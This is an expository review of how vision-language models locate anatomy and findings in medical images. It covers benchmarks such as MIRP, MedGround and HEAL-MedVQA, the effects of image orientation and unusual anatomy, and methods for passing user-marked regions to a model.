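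At a threshold of 0.5, all eight of an untrained model's boxes may fail. Every reward is then 0, so no box has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that image. If the threshold is 0.3 and two boxes pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful boxes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6, so the model can learn from the image. MedLoc-R1 therefore starts at 0.3 and raises the threshold toward 0.8 as the model improves.

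For a model with 3 billion parameters, the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 13.6% to 94.2% for the heel bone on X-rays. It rose from 35.8% to 94.5% for skin lesions in photographs and from 9.7% to 66.2% for thyroid nodules on ultrasound. Ordinary training on the same examples reached 92.0%, 90.3% and 62.4%, so most of the gain came from having correct boxes to learn from. Each dataset also has the same kind of target every time, so a model can do well by learning what a heel bone looks like, for example, while making little use of the words of the request.

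A stricter test of whether a model follows the request is to have it locate two different targets in the same image. *MedGround* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in its set of 35,480 examples, each with an image, a query and a box. The boxes come from experts' outlines in existing datasets, and a VLM wrote descriptions to match them. People checked a sample of the test examples and approved 78%, and only approved examples were used for scoring. In the two-target test, a model gets credit only if it locates both targets correctly, so it gets none for drawing the same box for both requests.

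On fetal ultrasound images, MedGemma-27B passed this test 12.7% of the time before training. Training on category names alone raised that to 27.0%, and training on the detailed descriptions raised it to 74.3%. On CT scans of lungs with COVID-19, the corresponding rates were 0.0%, 2.3% and 22.5%. Detailed wording in the training examples therefore helped the model tell one region from another. Ultrasound made up 60% of the training images, which may account for some of the difference between the ultrasound and CT results. For single targets in microscope images of bacteria, MedGemma-27B scored below 1% even after training.

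Researchers can also obtain boxes and outlines from routine clinical work. In *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT*, Church, Maqbool and colleagues (2026) collected the measuring lines and arrows that radiologists at one institution had drawn over ten years, and matched them to sentences in the reports. Software turned the marks into 105,000 three-dimensional outlines of findings such as cysts and hernias. LocusCT, the model trained on these outlines, hit 72.5% of findings in cancer patients and 77.3% in emergency patients, compared with at most 20.9% for existing models. A hit required a Dice score (twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes) of only 0.1, equivalent to an IoU of about 0.05, so many hits could be rough. The average Dice score was close to 0.5 in both groups. The hit rate ranged from 95% for cysts to 35% for diverticulitis, an inflammation whose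 edges blend into the surrounding tissue.

Most of these scores come from images similar to the training images, and performance can fall steeply on other kinds. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LocAnyMed*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 examples from CT, ultrasound, X-ray and optical images such as endoscopy. They measured F1, which balances the share of predicted boxes that are correct against the share of true boxes found. At an IoU of 0.5, training raised F1 from 10.6% to 85.6% on new images from the same collections. The trained model scored 33.6% on datasets excluded from training, and YOLO26, a conventional detector, fell from 78.6% to 0.8%.

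GPT-5.5, with no training on these examples, scored 30.2% and 29.1% on the same two tests. The specialist model's lead therefore shrank from 55 points to less than five on unfamiliar datasets. A hospital's own scans are also unfamiliar to such a model, so the 33.6% is the better guide to how it would perform there. GPT-5.5 is the newest general-purpose model in any of these box tests, and later models may score higher.

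## Judging relative positions in CT and MRI

To say whether the left kidney is below the stomach on a CT slice, a model only has to locate both organs roughly and compare their positions. Wolf and colleagues built a test of this skill called MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning), and in 2025 they reported results for the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to today's leading models, but later studies have reused the test.

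### Turning the slice

MIRP contains 4,878 abdominal CT slices, each with a yes-or-no question in the same form as "Is the left kidney below the stomach?" Segmentation software outlined the organs automatically, and the correct answer depends on the centers of the two outlines. The two structures are at least 50 pixels apart, and "yes" and "no" answers are equally common.

In the standard view, the front of the body is at the top of the image, so the left kidney, which lies near the spine, usually appears below the stomach. A model trained on enough anatomy text could guess this. Wolf and colleagues therefore flipped and rotated the slices at random and told the models to answer from the image rather than from knowledge of anatomy.

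For example, a model might be asked "Is the liver to the right of the stomach?" about a slice of 500 by 500 pixels. In the standard view, the center of the liver is 150 pixels from the left edge and 230 from the top, and the center of the stomach is 330 from the left and 180 from the top. Mirroring the slice changes each horizontal position x to 500 − x, so the liver moves to 350 and the stomach to 170.

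| Orientation | Liver center | Stomach center | Answer from the picture | Answer from a textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | (150, 230) | (330, 180) | No | Yes |
| Mirrored left to right | (350, 230) | (170, 180) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated by 180° | (350, 270) | (170, 320) | Yes | Yes |
| Rotated by 90° clockwise | (270, 150) | (320, 330) | No | Yes |

The textbook answer is always yes, because the liver is normally on the patient's right, but the correct answer depends on the image's orientation. A model that relies on memorized anatomy is therefore right in only two of the four rows, while one that compares the organs' positions in the image is right in all four.

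### The name of the organ pulls the answer

On the left-right questions, GPT-4o's answers matched the image 50.6% of the time, about chance, and matched textbook anatomy 75.7% of the time. Pixtral's answers showed the same pattern more weakly, at 50.8% and 57.4%. The other two models were near chance on both measures.

Wolf and colleagues then placed a letter on each of the two organs. When the question gave both the names and the letters, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?", GPT-4o scored about 60%. When it gave the letters alone, GPT-4o scored above 85%. The model could have used just the letters in both versions. This comparison is therefore better evidence that anatomical priors override the image than the left-right scores, which could also come from a model that can't recognize a liver and relies on typical anatomy instead.

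The result doesn't extend to all four models. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro did poorly even at comparing marks on a blank white picture, so their failure on CT may have little to do with anatomy.

A peer reviewer asked whether the unnatural orientations had caused the errors. Wolf and colleagues replied that the models also performed poorly in the standard view, and that GPT-4o and Pixtral did well only in the two orientations where the picture's left and right match the patient's. These are the mirrored and 180° rows of the table, where the textbook answer is correct.

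GPT-4o's 75.7% may partly reflect ambiguous terms in the questions. Radiologists use "left" and "right" for the patient's sides, and a radiologist who noticed that a slice was mirrored might give the textbook answer on purpose. "Below" can also mean lower in the body. The prompt asked for an answer from the image, and rewording that instruction brought no measurable improvement, but some of the errors may still come from confusion about which "left" the question meant. Either way, the clinician gets a reply that names the wrong side of the picture.

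### Newer models and other scans

In *A Modular Agent for Reliable and Auditable Spatial Relation Verification*, Abel, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2026) tested two more models on 938 MIRP questions. MedGemma scored 51.8% and Qwen2-VL 51.6%, so medical training had not helped. They then used each model only to manage the request. A parser turned the question into a triple such as (liver, left of, spleen), a conventional detector found the two organs, and a line of code compared the centers of their bounding boxes. With Qwen2-VL managing the request, this system scored 94.1%.

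Because each step leaves a record, the researchers could trace all 55 errors. Imprecise boxes caused 28, misread questions 15 and undetected organs 12. The 94.1% result shows that the slices contain the answer. But the detector had trained on scans of other patients from the same collections and, like the conventional detector in the LocAnyMed study, it may do much worse on unfamiliar scans.

VLMs can usually tell left from right in ordinary pictures. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports that open models from the Qwen and InternVL families answered 72% to 93% of left-right questions about such pictures correctly. One of its experiments mirrored only the codes that give the vision encoder each patch's horizontal position, leaving the pixels unchanged. Among questions that the main models had answered correctly for both the original picture and a flipped copy,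 this reversed 83% to 95% of the left-right answers but at most 8% of the up-down answers. These models therefore use the layout of the image, so the failures on CT probably come from not linking an organ's name to its place in the scan.

Models also score low on scans in their usual orientation. In *Lost in Volume*, Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept whole scans on 9,077 questions about location, drawn from radiologists' reports on chest CT. The average accuracy was 34%, and the best model, CT-Chat, reached 44%. The answers were free text, so there is no simple chance level to compare with. On knee and brain MRI, *Beyond a Single Frame* (2026) found that ten models often described a region sensibly but located findings poorly in the image.

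Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, tried to remove questions that models could answer from memory. They gave three language models each multiple-choice question without the scan and discarded any question that two of them answered correctly. On the remaining questions about direction, size and volume, GPT-5.4 averaged 39%, against 25% for guessing. Some of the other scores are hard to explain. LLaVA-Med, a small model from 2024, got 74% on questions about direction, and HuatuoGPT-Vision averaged under 2%. That average is far below chance, so most of HuatuoGPT-Vision's replies were probably not valid choices.

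### MIS-Ground and the orientation of the scan

Yu, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Spatial Grounding with Semantic Sampling*, examined what makes anatomy harder or easier for a VLM to locate. They considered the type of scan, the direction of the slice, the coordinate system, and whether the question uses anatomical terms, plain directions or relations between structures. They use their test, MIS-Ground, to look for specific weaknesses of this kind.

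The paper also proposes a remedy, semantic sampling, which is applied while the model generates its answer. It therefore needs no further training, and it isn't tied to a particular model. It raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B, an open general-purpose model, by 13.06%. Since the model itself is unchanged, the gain suggests that some errors arise when the model produces its answer, after it has processed the image.

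A model can use memorized anatomy to answer many questions phrased in anatomical terms, so higher accuracy alone does not show that it reads the scan better. Testing it on the same questions without the image, as a text-only control, can show how much the image helps. If a model got 700 of 1,000 such questions right with the image and 650 without it, the image would have added only 50 correct answers.

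The coordinate system is easy to get wrong. A scan file stores the image as a block of numbers, and its header records which way each axis runs through the body. Viewing software reads the header and turns the slice to a standard orientation. A program that skips this step may show the slice rotated or mirrored. A hospital that connects a VLM directly to its scan files could make this mistake without noticing.

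Orientation may also affect how useful marks are. Yu and colleagues found that labels, bounding boxes and shaded overlays had varying effects on how well models located anatomy, possibly because a mark shows where a structure is in the picture but not which side of the picture is the patient's left. If a mark leads the model to compare positions in the picture instead of relying on memory, its answers improve when the picture's left matches the patient's left and get worse when the sides are reversed. A hospital that plans to use marks should therefore test them in the orientation it will use.

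The order of the images can also matter. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), models reported which side of the brain a lesion was on, first with the MRI slices in their original order and then with the same slices in reverse order. Models such as GPT-5.4 changed their answer between left and right in up to 20.5% of cases with T2 images, a common type of MRI. Reversing the order does not move the lesion, so at least one of the two answers was wrong.

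### How far memory can carry a score

MIRP turns its images at random, so textbook knowledge of anatomy doesn't help on average, and a model with no other skill scores 50%. That knowledge helps much more in a test that asks about the patient's anatomy rather than a particular picture, because questions such as whether the spine is behind the aorta have the same answer for almost every patient. A model can therefore score at chance in MIRP and look competent on such a test. GPT-4o's left-right answers in MIRP scored 50.6%, but would have scored 75.7% if textbook anatomy had been the standard.

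Newer models may also read scans better. Qwen3-VL-32B is newer and larger than the open models that Wolf and colleagues tested. Running it on MIRP's turned slices would directly test whether it does more than recall anatomy.

Scores also depend on how a test treats invalid answers, which MIRP counts as wrong. If a model gives invalid replies to 20 of 100 questions and gets 60 of the other 80 right, it scores 60% under MIRP's rule but would score 75% if the invalid replies were dropped. Dropping them also makes the test easier if models give more invalid replies to hard questions.

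### Patients whose anatomy is unusual

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on real patients whose anatomy differs from the textbook. It matches 100 images of rare anatomy, including situs inversus and fused kidneys, with 100 typical images. The questions are simple, such as which side of the body the tip of the heart is on.

Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. Three medical students scored 91% on typical anatomy and 83% on rare anatomy. GPT-5, the best model on the rare images, got 44% of them right. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. The models date from 2025. The set has only a few images of each condition (four for the position of the heart), so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one variant.

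Telling the models that the image might show non-standard anatomy raised accuracy on the rare images by 4 to 14 points for seven of eight models and lowered it for the eighth. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. But when the prompt wrongly described the rare form as normal, models began to fail on typical images. A mistaken note in the patient's record could have the same effect.

Mayer and colleagues also had two models draw a box around each structure, then counted the boxes. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the right number for 84% of typical images but only 10% of rare ones. The expectation therefore affects where the model places structures as well as what it writes, and asking it to draw boxes before answering would not have prevented its errors on these patients.

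Adding a detector or automatic marks, as Abel and colleagues did, may not protect them either. In *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, Rassekh (2026) mirrored ordinary CT scans to imitate situs inversus and ran two widely trained segmentation tools on them: CADS and TotalSegmentator, which supplied MIRP's outlines. Rassekh compared each tool's outlines before and after mirroring using the Dice score, where 1 means complete overlap. With both tools, the score was 0.00 for the spleen and between 0.33 and 0.40 for the liver. In one example, the tools swapped the liver and spleen labels.

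Neither tool gave a warning. Their developers had trained them without mirrored images, because mirroring turns a left kidney into what looks like a right one. Mirroring the images and swapping their left and right labels might solve this, but Rassekh did not test it. Situs inversus affects about one person in 10,000, so few patients face this error. Checking which side the liver is on before using the outlines would catch many cases.

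The effects of surgery and tumors are harder to imitate. Turning a slice moves everything together, while a tumor may push the stomach aside and leave the liver and spine in place. A model could pass MIRP by finding the spine, working out how the slice has been turned and applying the textbook layout, but it would still place a displaced stomach in the usual position. Testing for this requires scans of patients with displaced or missing organs, each paired with an ordinary scan, with the same question asked about both.

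## Answering about a region the user has marked

A clinician who doubts that a model will find a region from its name can mark the region instead. The model must then receive the mark in a form it can use and answer about what lies inside it. In 2023 and 2024, researchers compared several ways of passing a region to a model. The models they tested are now obsolete, but their experiments included a check that many later experiments lack.

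### Early tests with circles and rectangles

*Localized Questions in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) defines a localized question as a question plus a mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 for every pixel in the region and a 0 elsewhere. The paper uses three datasets. DME-VQA has 679 photographs of the retina, with questions such as whether a randomly placed circle contains hard exudates (fatty deposits from leaking blood vessels). RIS-VQA consists of video frames from robotic surgery, and INSEGCAT-VQA of video frames from cataract surgery. Questions in both ask whether a randomly placed rectangle contains a particular instrument, and the answer is yes if even one pixel of the instrument lies inside.

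In the two surgical datasets, half of the answers are yes and half are no. A model that received the image and the question but no region had an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level. Any higher score must therefore come from information about the region.

The researchers passed on that information in four ways. They typed the region's coordinates into the question, blacked out everything outside the region, drew its outline on the image, or applied the mask inside the network. In the last design, the network weights each part of the image by its relevance to the question, then multiplies by the mask:

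masked feature = image feature × attention × mask

Since the mask is 0 outside the region, no feature from outside it reaches the final step, a hard limit that an ordinary VLM lacks. The surroundings can still have some influence, because the network processes the whole image before it applies the mask.

This design did best on all three datasets. On robotic surgery, its AUC was 0.885, compared with 0.842 for blacking out the surroundings, 0.835 for the outline and 0.677 for typed coordinates. On the retina questions, typed coordinates barely helped, and the model scored 57.7% with them and 57.6% with no region.

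Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2024), in *Targeted Visual Prompting for Medical Visual Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with a vision encoder joined to the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. They added a condition in which the model received only the region's surroundings, and another, their own proposal, in which it received the whole image with the region outlined, plus a separate crop of the region. The table gives the accuracy on questions about regions.

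| What the model received | Retina | Robotic surgery | Cataract surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No region | 57.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Coordinates in the text | 62.1% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| Mask inside the network (2023 model) | 84.2% | 82.7% | 88.1% |
| Only the region visible | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Outline drawn on the image | 86.9% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| Only the surroundings visible | 88.1% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
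| Outlined image plus crop | 90.3% | 92.6% | 95.5% |

Typing the region's coordinates into the question again worked worst of all the ways to specify the region. Tascon-Morales and colleagues had separated the digits to make them easier for the language model to process, but running them together or replacing them with words did not improve the result. The researchers suspect that the model could not match numbers in the text to places in the image. It had at most about 39,000 questions per dataset to learn this from.

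Oddly, models did better with the region hidden than with only the region visible. One reason is that an instrument is usually longer than the rectangle, so a model can identify the hidden tip from the handle. Another is that the size and position of the hidden area can predict the answer. In the cataract videos, the regions with a "yes" answer cluster in one part of the frame. In retinal photographs with many lesions, the regions with a "no" answer were often smaller.

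A model can therefore use a region's position without using its contents. The combined method, which adds the contents to the surroundings, was only 2.2, 0.8 and 0.3 points more accurate than using the surroundings alone. Its errors were spread more evenly over the image, however, which suggests that it relied less on position. Neither paper lists a baseline that receives the question and the region's position but no image, which would show how accurately a model can answer using position alone.

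### Boxes as numbers, boxes as vectors

A model can learn to use typed coordinates with enough training. *Interpretable Bilingual Multimodal Large Language Model for Diverse Biomedical Tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedRegA, which receives a box as four whole numbers from 0 to 999, scaled to the image's size. If the box's left edge is at pixel 600 in an image 1,500 pixels wide, the first number is 400. The numbers appear in the question between two special markers. The vision encoder doesn't receive them, so the language model has to match them to the right image tokens.

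MedRegA was trained to identify what is in a marked region using 550,000 examples based on about 285,000 images. In around half the examples, the model had to name what was in a given box, and in the rest it had to draw the box for a given name. After this training, it correctly named 73.1% of boxed anatomical structures and 59.4% of boxed lesions. None of the five other models in the comparison exceeded 3% on either task, but they had not been trained on this kind of medical question.

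Some of those correct names may have come from where organs usually appear in a scan. In a standard abdominal CT slice, a large box on the left side of the picture probably contains the liver, and a model can infer that from the box's four coordinates alone. Lesions have no usual place, which may be one reason the score for them was lower. Wang, Wang and colleagues offer another reason, that lesions are smaller and more varied in shape.

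MedRegA can also draw its own boxes and then answer with their coordinates in the prompt. On one set of spine X-rays, this raised its F1 score for naming diseases from about 30% to 62%. Unlike cropping, which made several models less accurate on SLAKE, this method leaves the whole image in view.

*MedP-CLIP* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds the user's mark into the image encoder. A standard encoder produces the same image tokens whatever the user asks. MedP-CLIP first turns a box or a point into a few vectors that represent its position and type. Attention then passes information from the image patches to these vectors, and from the vectors back to the patches. The encoder's output for the same CT slice therefore depends on where the user marks it. The rest of the slice remains available, so this is a much softer limit than the mask of 2023.

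The training data came from 6.4 million images with 97.3 million outlined regions, which GPT-4o described. For each image, the software randomly chose a point, a box, an exact outline, or a point with a box, and sometimes gave no mark. This prepares the model for the rough marks a busy clinician is likely to make.

To test the encoder on questions, Peng and colleagues put it into LLaVA-Med, an open medical VLM, and trained the combined model on MeCoVQA-R, which has 126,661 training questions and 2,637 test questions about marked regions. The combined model reached 67.96% precision, which penalizes wrong content in an answer, and 70.36% recall, which penalizes omissions. The original LLaVA-Med scored 15.47% and 34.86%. MedPLIB is the more informative comparison because it is also a medical model that accepts marked regions, and it scored 64.92% and 63.84%.

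The paper illustrates the difference with a box around a pancreas. MedPLIB and the original LLaVA-Med called it the aorta or the spine and described findings that were not there, while the new model named it correctly. This is a single example, and MedP-CLIP makes similar mistakes. It identified a liver cyst as the gallbladder when given one point and as the pancreas when given a box. Peng and colleagues attribute the second error to the elongated shape inside the box. The model recognized the cyst only when given several points.

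*MIMO* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) encodes points and boxes in much the same way but leaves the image encoder unchanged. The model places the vectors for the mark beside those for the image and the text, and a module called the aligner uses learned query vectors to extract information from all three for the language model. When a question came with a box or point, MIMO's answers scored 0.397 for overlap with the wording of the reference answers (ROUGE-L, on a scale from 0 to 1). The aligner made almost no difference to this score, which was 0.387 without it. It improved the outlining of the structure more, raising the mean IoU from 0.526 to 0.586.

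The questions are a weak test of whether MIMO uses the box. GPT-4o wrote them from organ labels and reference texts, without access to the images. One question is about the functions of the boxed area "that appears to be conical and situated in the chest". That description suggests the heart, so a model could answer without the box or the image.

Some models have region tokens but no way for the user to choose the region. The model in *MEDSIGHT* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes an image and a text, and a module trained on outlined organs and lesions produces the region tokens from the image. Removing these tokens lowered the model's accuracy on VQA-RAD's closed questions from 79.9% to 72.8% but raised its score on a set of medical exam questions from 51.3% to 54.7%. The tokens evidently carry useful detail, but a clinician can't use them to direct the model to one lesion.

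### Marks drawn on the image

Most general-purpose models have no separate input for a region, so the user has to draw on the image. *Look & Mark* (2025) tested this on chest X-rays by adding boxes, or a heat map of where radiologists had looked, before asking for a report. Although the boxes cover part of the image, they improved the reports' scores for wording and clinical content, even in general models without medical training. A box may have helped just by showing that there was something to report.

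Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts*, trained a model on images with such marks. In their system, MedVP, a language model extracts the relevant organ or disease from the question, a detector locates it in the image, and software marks it with a rectangle, an ellipse or a scribble. The prompt then includes an instruction to pay attention to that mark. Training with marks raised accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions from 87.2% to 92.9%, and on PMC-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from medical papers, from 54.1% to 58.3%.

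The researchers then removed 80% of the marks from the test images. The 4.2-point gain on PMC-VQA shrank by only 0.4 points, as did the 4.4-point gain on VQA-RAD's closed questions. The 5.7-point gain on SLAKE's closed questions shrank by 3.4 points, so the marks still mattered during testing there. The detector had been trained on SLAKE's own boxes, so its marks may have been more accurate on those images.

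Zhu and colleagues describe the small losses as robustness. They suggest that the important regions are in similar places in the training and test images, so the model has learned to focus on those places. This would have a drawback for clinicians, because the model may focus on the usual place instead of the box the clinician has drawn. The absolute scores also call for some caution, because an earlier stage of training used descriptions of all 642 SLAKE images, including the test images.

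### Naming labelled structures

Current general-purpose models can often name a marked structure. Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, gave three models 30 radiographs with 196 numbered structures. Each model received the original film and a colored copy with the numbers, and had to name each numbered structure. Two anatomists scored the answers.

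Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.7% in its normal mode and 85.7% with longer reasoning. ChatGPT-5 improved from 60.7% to 77.6%, while Grok 4 stayed near 48%. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Averaged across the models, accuracy was 89% for the knee and 45% for the neck, where many structures overlap.

The wrong answers were often what the paper calls "safe guesses". In one wrist image, the numbers marked the trapezoid and the capitate, but ChatGPT-5 answered with the scaphoid and the lunate, the bones students usually list first. It apparently repeated this familiar order instead of checking which bone each number marked. Such errors occurred in 4 of 24 hand and wrist questions.

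In the skull, models tended to name the bone in front of a sinus rather than the sinus. The task is difficult partly because structures overlap on a radiograph. A number over the frontal sinus is also over the frontal bone, and a box over the left lower lobe also covers part of the upper lobe, so the user has to name the structure as well as mark it.

Sivri and colleagues repeated the test two weeks later. Gemini and Grok gave nearly the same answers, but ChatGPT-5's answers agreed only moderately with its earlier ones when it used longer reasoning (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement). The images and numbers were the same both times, so the repeat measured consistency. Swapping the numbers on two bones would have shown whether the models swapped the names too.

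### Reports written region by region

A model can also divide the film into regions itself. RGRG, a 2023 model, detects 29 regions of a chest X-ray, selects those worth mentioning and writes a separate sentence for each. This makes it easy to trace a sentence to its region, but no step checks whether the sentences contradict each other.

Gao, Marshall and colleagues (2026) give examples of RGRG's errors in *Anatomy-Guided Radiology Report Generation With Pathology-Aware Regional Prompts*. In one, RGRG described fluid around the right lung and later said there was none. In another, it missed fluid on both sides and reported line-shaped opacities in the wrong lung. The researchers attribute this to the reversal of left and right on a radiograph.

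Their own model also detects 29 regions, but a second detector looks for diseases, and software assigns each disease to the region whose box it overlaps most. The language model then writes the whole report from all the regions and their assigned diseases. Without the assigned diseases, the F1 score for findings was 8.9 points lower. But each region can have only one disease, so if a lung base has both fluid and consolidation, the software drops one of them.

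Experts judged that 3% of the new model's reports could lead to serious harm, compared with 14% for RGRG. CheXagent and PromptMRG, which do not build their reports from detected regions, also had a rate of 3%, so using regions does not explain the low rate. A review of the dangerous reports found that many described common findings wrongly or put them in the wrong place.

It is unclear how often these systems confuse left and right, because the evidence consists of examples. The F1 score relies on CheXbert, software that extracts findings from a report but not the side they are on. A report can therefore get a full score even if it places fluid in the left lung instead of the right. MedRegA's chest reports, which include a box for each structure, offer a slightly better measure. The model located 76.6% of the regions correctly but matched region to structure correctly in only 62.3% of cases.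 This score does not separate left-right swaps from other mismatches.

### Moving the box

If most of the boxes in a test surround a lesion, a model asked whether each box contains one can score well by ignoring the boxes and always answering yes. Most boxes are likely to surround a lesion when they come from existing outlines, because people outline findings that are present. A high score doesn't show that the model used the box unless its answer changes when the box moves to a place with a different correct answer.

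The surgical datasets of Tascon-Morales and colleagues come closest to a large-scale check of whether answers depend on the marked region. Their regions are random, their answers are balanced, and accuracy falls to chance without the region. MeCoVQA-R, MedRegA's naming test and MIMO's questions are more clinically ambitious, but the main results on them do not compare a box in the right place with the same box elsewhere.

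Peng and colleagues compared results with and without a mark on brain MRI scans. MedP-CLIP classified 58.6% of the scans correctly with no mark, 69.8% with a point and 79.4% with a box, so the mark affected its answers. BiomedCLIP, which can't receive a mark, classified 92.0% of the same scans correctly, so the task did not require one. The 21-point gain from the box is therefore weak evidence that MedP-CLIP would answer correctly about two different boxes in one image. In the earlier SLAKE experiment with wrong boxes, Wu and colleagues changed the descriptions at the same time, so the effect of the boxes alone is unknown.

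Zhu and colleagues give examples where the detector put a mark in the wrong place. When the abnormality was in the left lobe but the mark was on the right, the model answered "right lobe". A mark on a normal image could lead it to report an abnormality. When asked how many kidneys were visible, it sometimes appeared to count the marks. The model's answers in these cases follow the mark, but they treat the mark itself as evidence.

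A moved-box test therefore needs questions whose answers depend on what is inside the box. On a film with consolidation only in the left lower lobe, a tester could place one box there and another of the same size over clear lung, and ask "Is there consolidation in the box?" each time. The model passes only if it answers yes for the first box and no for the second. A model that ignores the box or treats every box as a sign of disease always fails, and one that guesses at random passes a quarter of the time. The answer should still be no if the second box is moved to another clear area. Across the whole set, boxes with and without consolidation should appear equally often in each part of the film, or a model could pass by learning where pneumonia is most common.

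## Changing the region or the wording of the question

Researchers can run a version of the moved-box check by changing the question instead of the image. If a film shows pneumonia only in the left lower lung, a model should answer yes to "Does the left lower lung have pneumonia?" and no when the question names the right upper lung. A model that follows region constraints reliably must also give the same answer when a rewording keeps the meaning.

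### A different region in the question

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Before Answering*, built a test of region changes called HEAL-MedVQA. It has about 67,000 question-answer pairs on 34,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR in Boston and VinDr-CXR in Vietnam. About two thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers. The full set of questions covers eight regions, such as the heart and the right lower lung, which three radiologists outlined on the test X-rays.

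Software then matched diseases to regions. VinDr-CXR comes with boxes marking 22 types of findings. For MIMIC-CXR, a detector drew the boxes, and the researchers used the patients' reports to filter out false detections. A disease counted as present in a region if more than half of its box lay inside the region's outline.

The Textual Perturbation Test uses questions that a model correctly answered with yes. The researchers replace either the region or the disease in each question with another term and ask again. The score is the share of answers that change to no, so a model that changed 150 of 200 correct yes answers to no would score 0.75.

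The Visual Perturbation Test keeps the question the same but changes the film. Software cuts the named region out of the film of another patient without the diagnosis, resizes it and blends it over the same region of the original film. The score is again the share of answers that change from yes to no. The table gives the scores on MIMIC-CXR.

| Model | Region changed in the question | Disease changed in the question | Region pasted over in the film |
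|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.410 |
| GPT-4o | 0.594 | 0.603 | 0.557 |
| CheXagent | 0.621 | 0.650 | 0.631 |
| BioMedGPT | 0.687 | 0.610 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.696 |

Taken at face value, the results show that GPT-4o still answered yes about 40% of the time when the question was changed to ask about another region, compared with about 25% for LLaVA-Med. The comparison is uneven because Nguyen and colleagues had trained the open models, including LLaVA-Med, on HEAL-MedVQA's training questions, but tested GPT-4o and Gemini without that training.

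All of these are earlier models. The paper's March 2026 version also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, but it reports only their F1 scores on ordinary questions, which don't show whether their answers follow the region.

### Other reasons for a change of answer

A "yes" can still be correct after the region has changed, since some findings, such as fluid around the lungs, are often present on both sides. The paper describes the replacement as a "valid co-occurring term" but does not mention checking that the disease is absent from the new region. The researchers' own maps of diseases and regions would have made this check possible. If the disease were also in the new region in 20% of cases, a perfect model would score only 0.80, not far above LLaVA-Med's score.

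The rule for assigning diseases to regions adds to the problem. Suppose 60% of a consolidation's bounding box lies in the lower lung and 40% in the upper lung. The rule assigns it only to the lower lung, although a radiologist asked about the upper lung might reasonably say yes. After software pastes over the lower lung, the other 40% is still visible, so a model that still answers yes may be basing its answer on the image.

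Pasting also leaves traces that could themselves change a model's answer. The new region may differ from the rest of the film in brightness or sharpness, and ribs may no longer line up at its edge. The radiologists' outlines and the blending make the paste neater, but they don't measure how the traces affect answers. One control would be to paste in the same region from a patient who does have the disease, so that the answer should remain yes. If 70% of answers turned to no after a healthy paste and 25% after a diseased one, only the difference of 45 points could count as a response to the disease. The paper describes no such control. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) uses matched edits for a related test.

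Finally, a model inclined to say no scores higher on both tests, because they count only changes from yes to no and don't check whether a no turns to yes when it should. A model that ignored the region and answered each new question at random, with a 60% chance of no, would score 0.60, slightly more than GPT-4o. HEAL-MedVQA does include questions about diseases that are absent, but the flip scores don't correct for a model's general preference for one answer. A model that keeps answering yes in most cases has probably not followed the change, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model has followed it, since the answer may turn to no for other reasons.

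### Outlining the region before answering

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a remedy, Localize-before-Answer (LobA). They trained LLaVA-Med to begin its reply by stating where the region in the question is. Instead of coordinates, the model generates a special token, and a segmentation model called MedSAM uses that token's internal vector to outline the region. The software then runs the question again with more attention on the patches inside the outline:

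new weight of a patch = βᵐ × old weight ÷ (sum of βᵐ × old weight over all patches)

Here m is 1 for a patch inside the outline and 0 for one outside, and the researchers set β to 2. Suppose the left lower lung receives 10% of the attention. The method doubles its share from 0.1 to 0.2 and leaves the rest at 0.9, so after dividing by the total of 1.1, the lung has 18%. The other 82% still goes elsewhere, so the method increases attention to the region without restricting it there.

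A further step compares the model's answer probabilities before and after the change in attention:

final probability ∝ (probability after)^1.3 ÷ (probability before)^0.3

If the probability of "yes" was 60% before the extra attention and 50% after it, the formula gives a final probability of about 47%. It pushes the answer further in the same direction as the extra attention did.

On MIMIC-CXR, LobA raised LLaVA-Med's score for a changed region from 0.764 to 0.792 and its score for a pasted region from 0.696 to 0.734. Prompt Highlighter, an existing method, achieved more than half of each gain, with scores of 0.783 and 0.720, but it needs a person to select the region, while LobA finds it automatically. LobA did slightly worse than the comparison model on the roughly 9% of test data where the region's outline was very poor (a Dice score below 0.25).

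Training the model to outline did little by itself. In a separate comparison, the paste score was 0.743 for the original model, 0.738 after training with outlines, and 0.759 once the extra attention was added. Chen and colleagues had found much the same on SLAKE. The absolute figures should be treated with caution, because the paper describes them as averages over the two collections, but LobA's main results are 0.734 and 0.701, and an average can't be higher than both.

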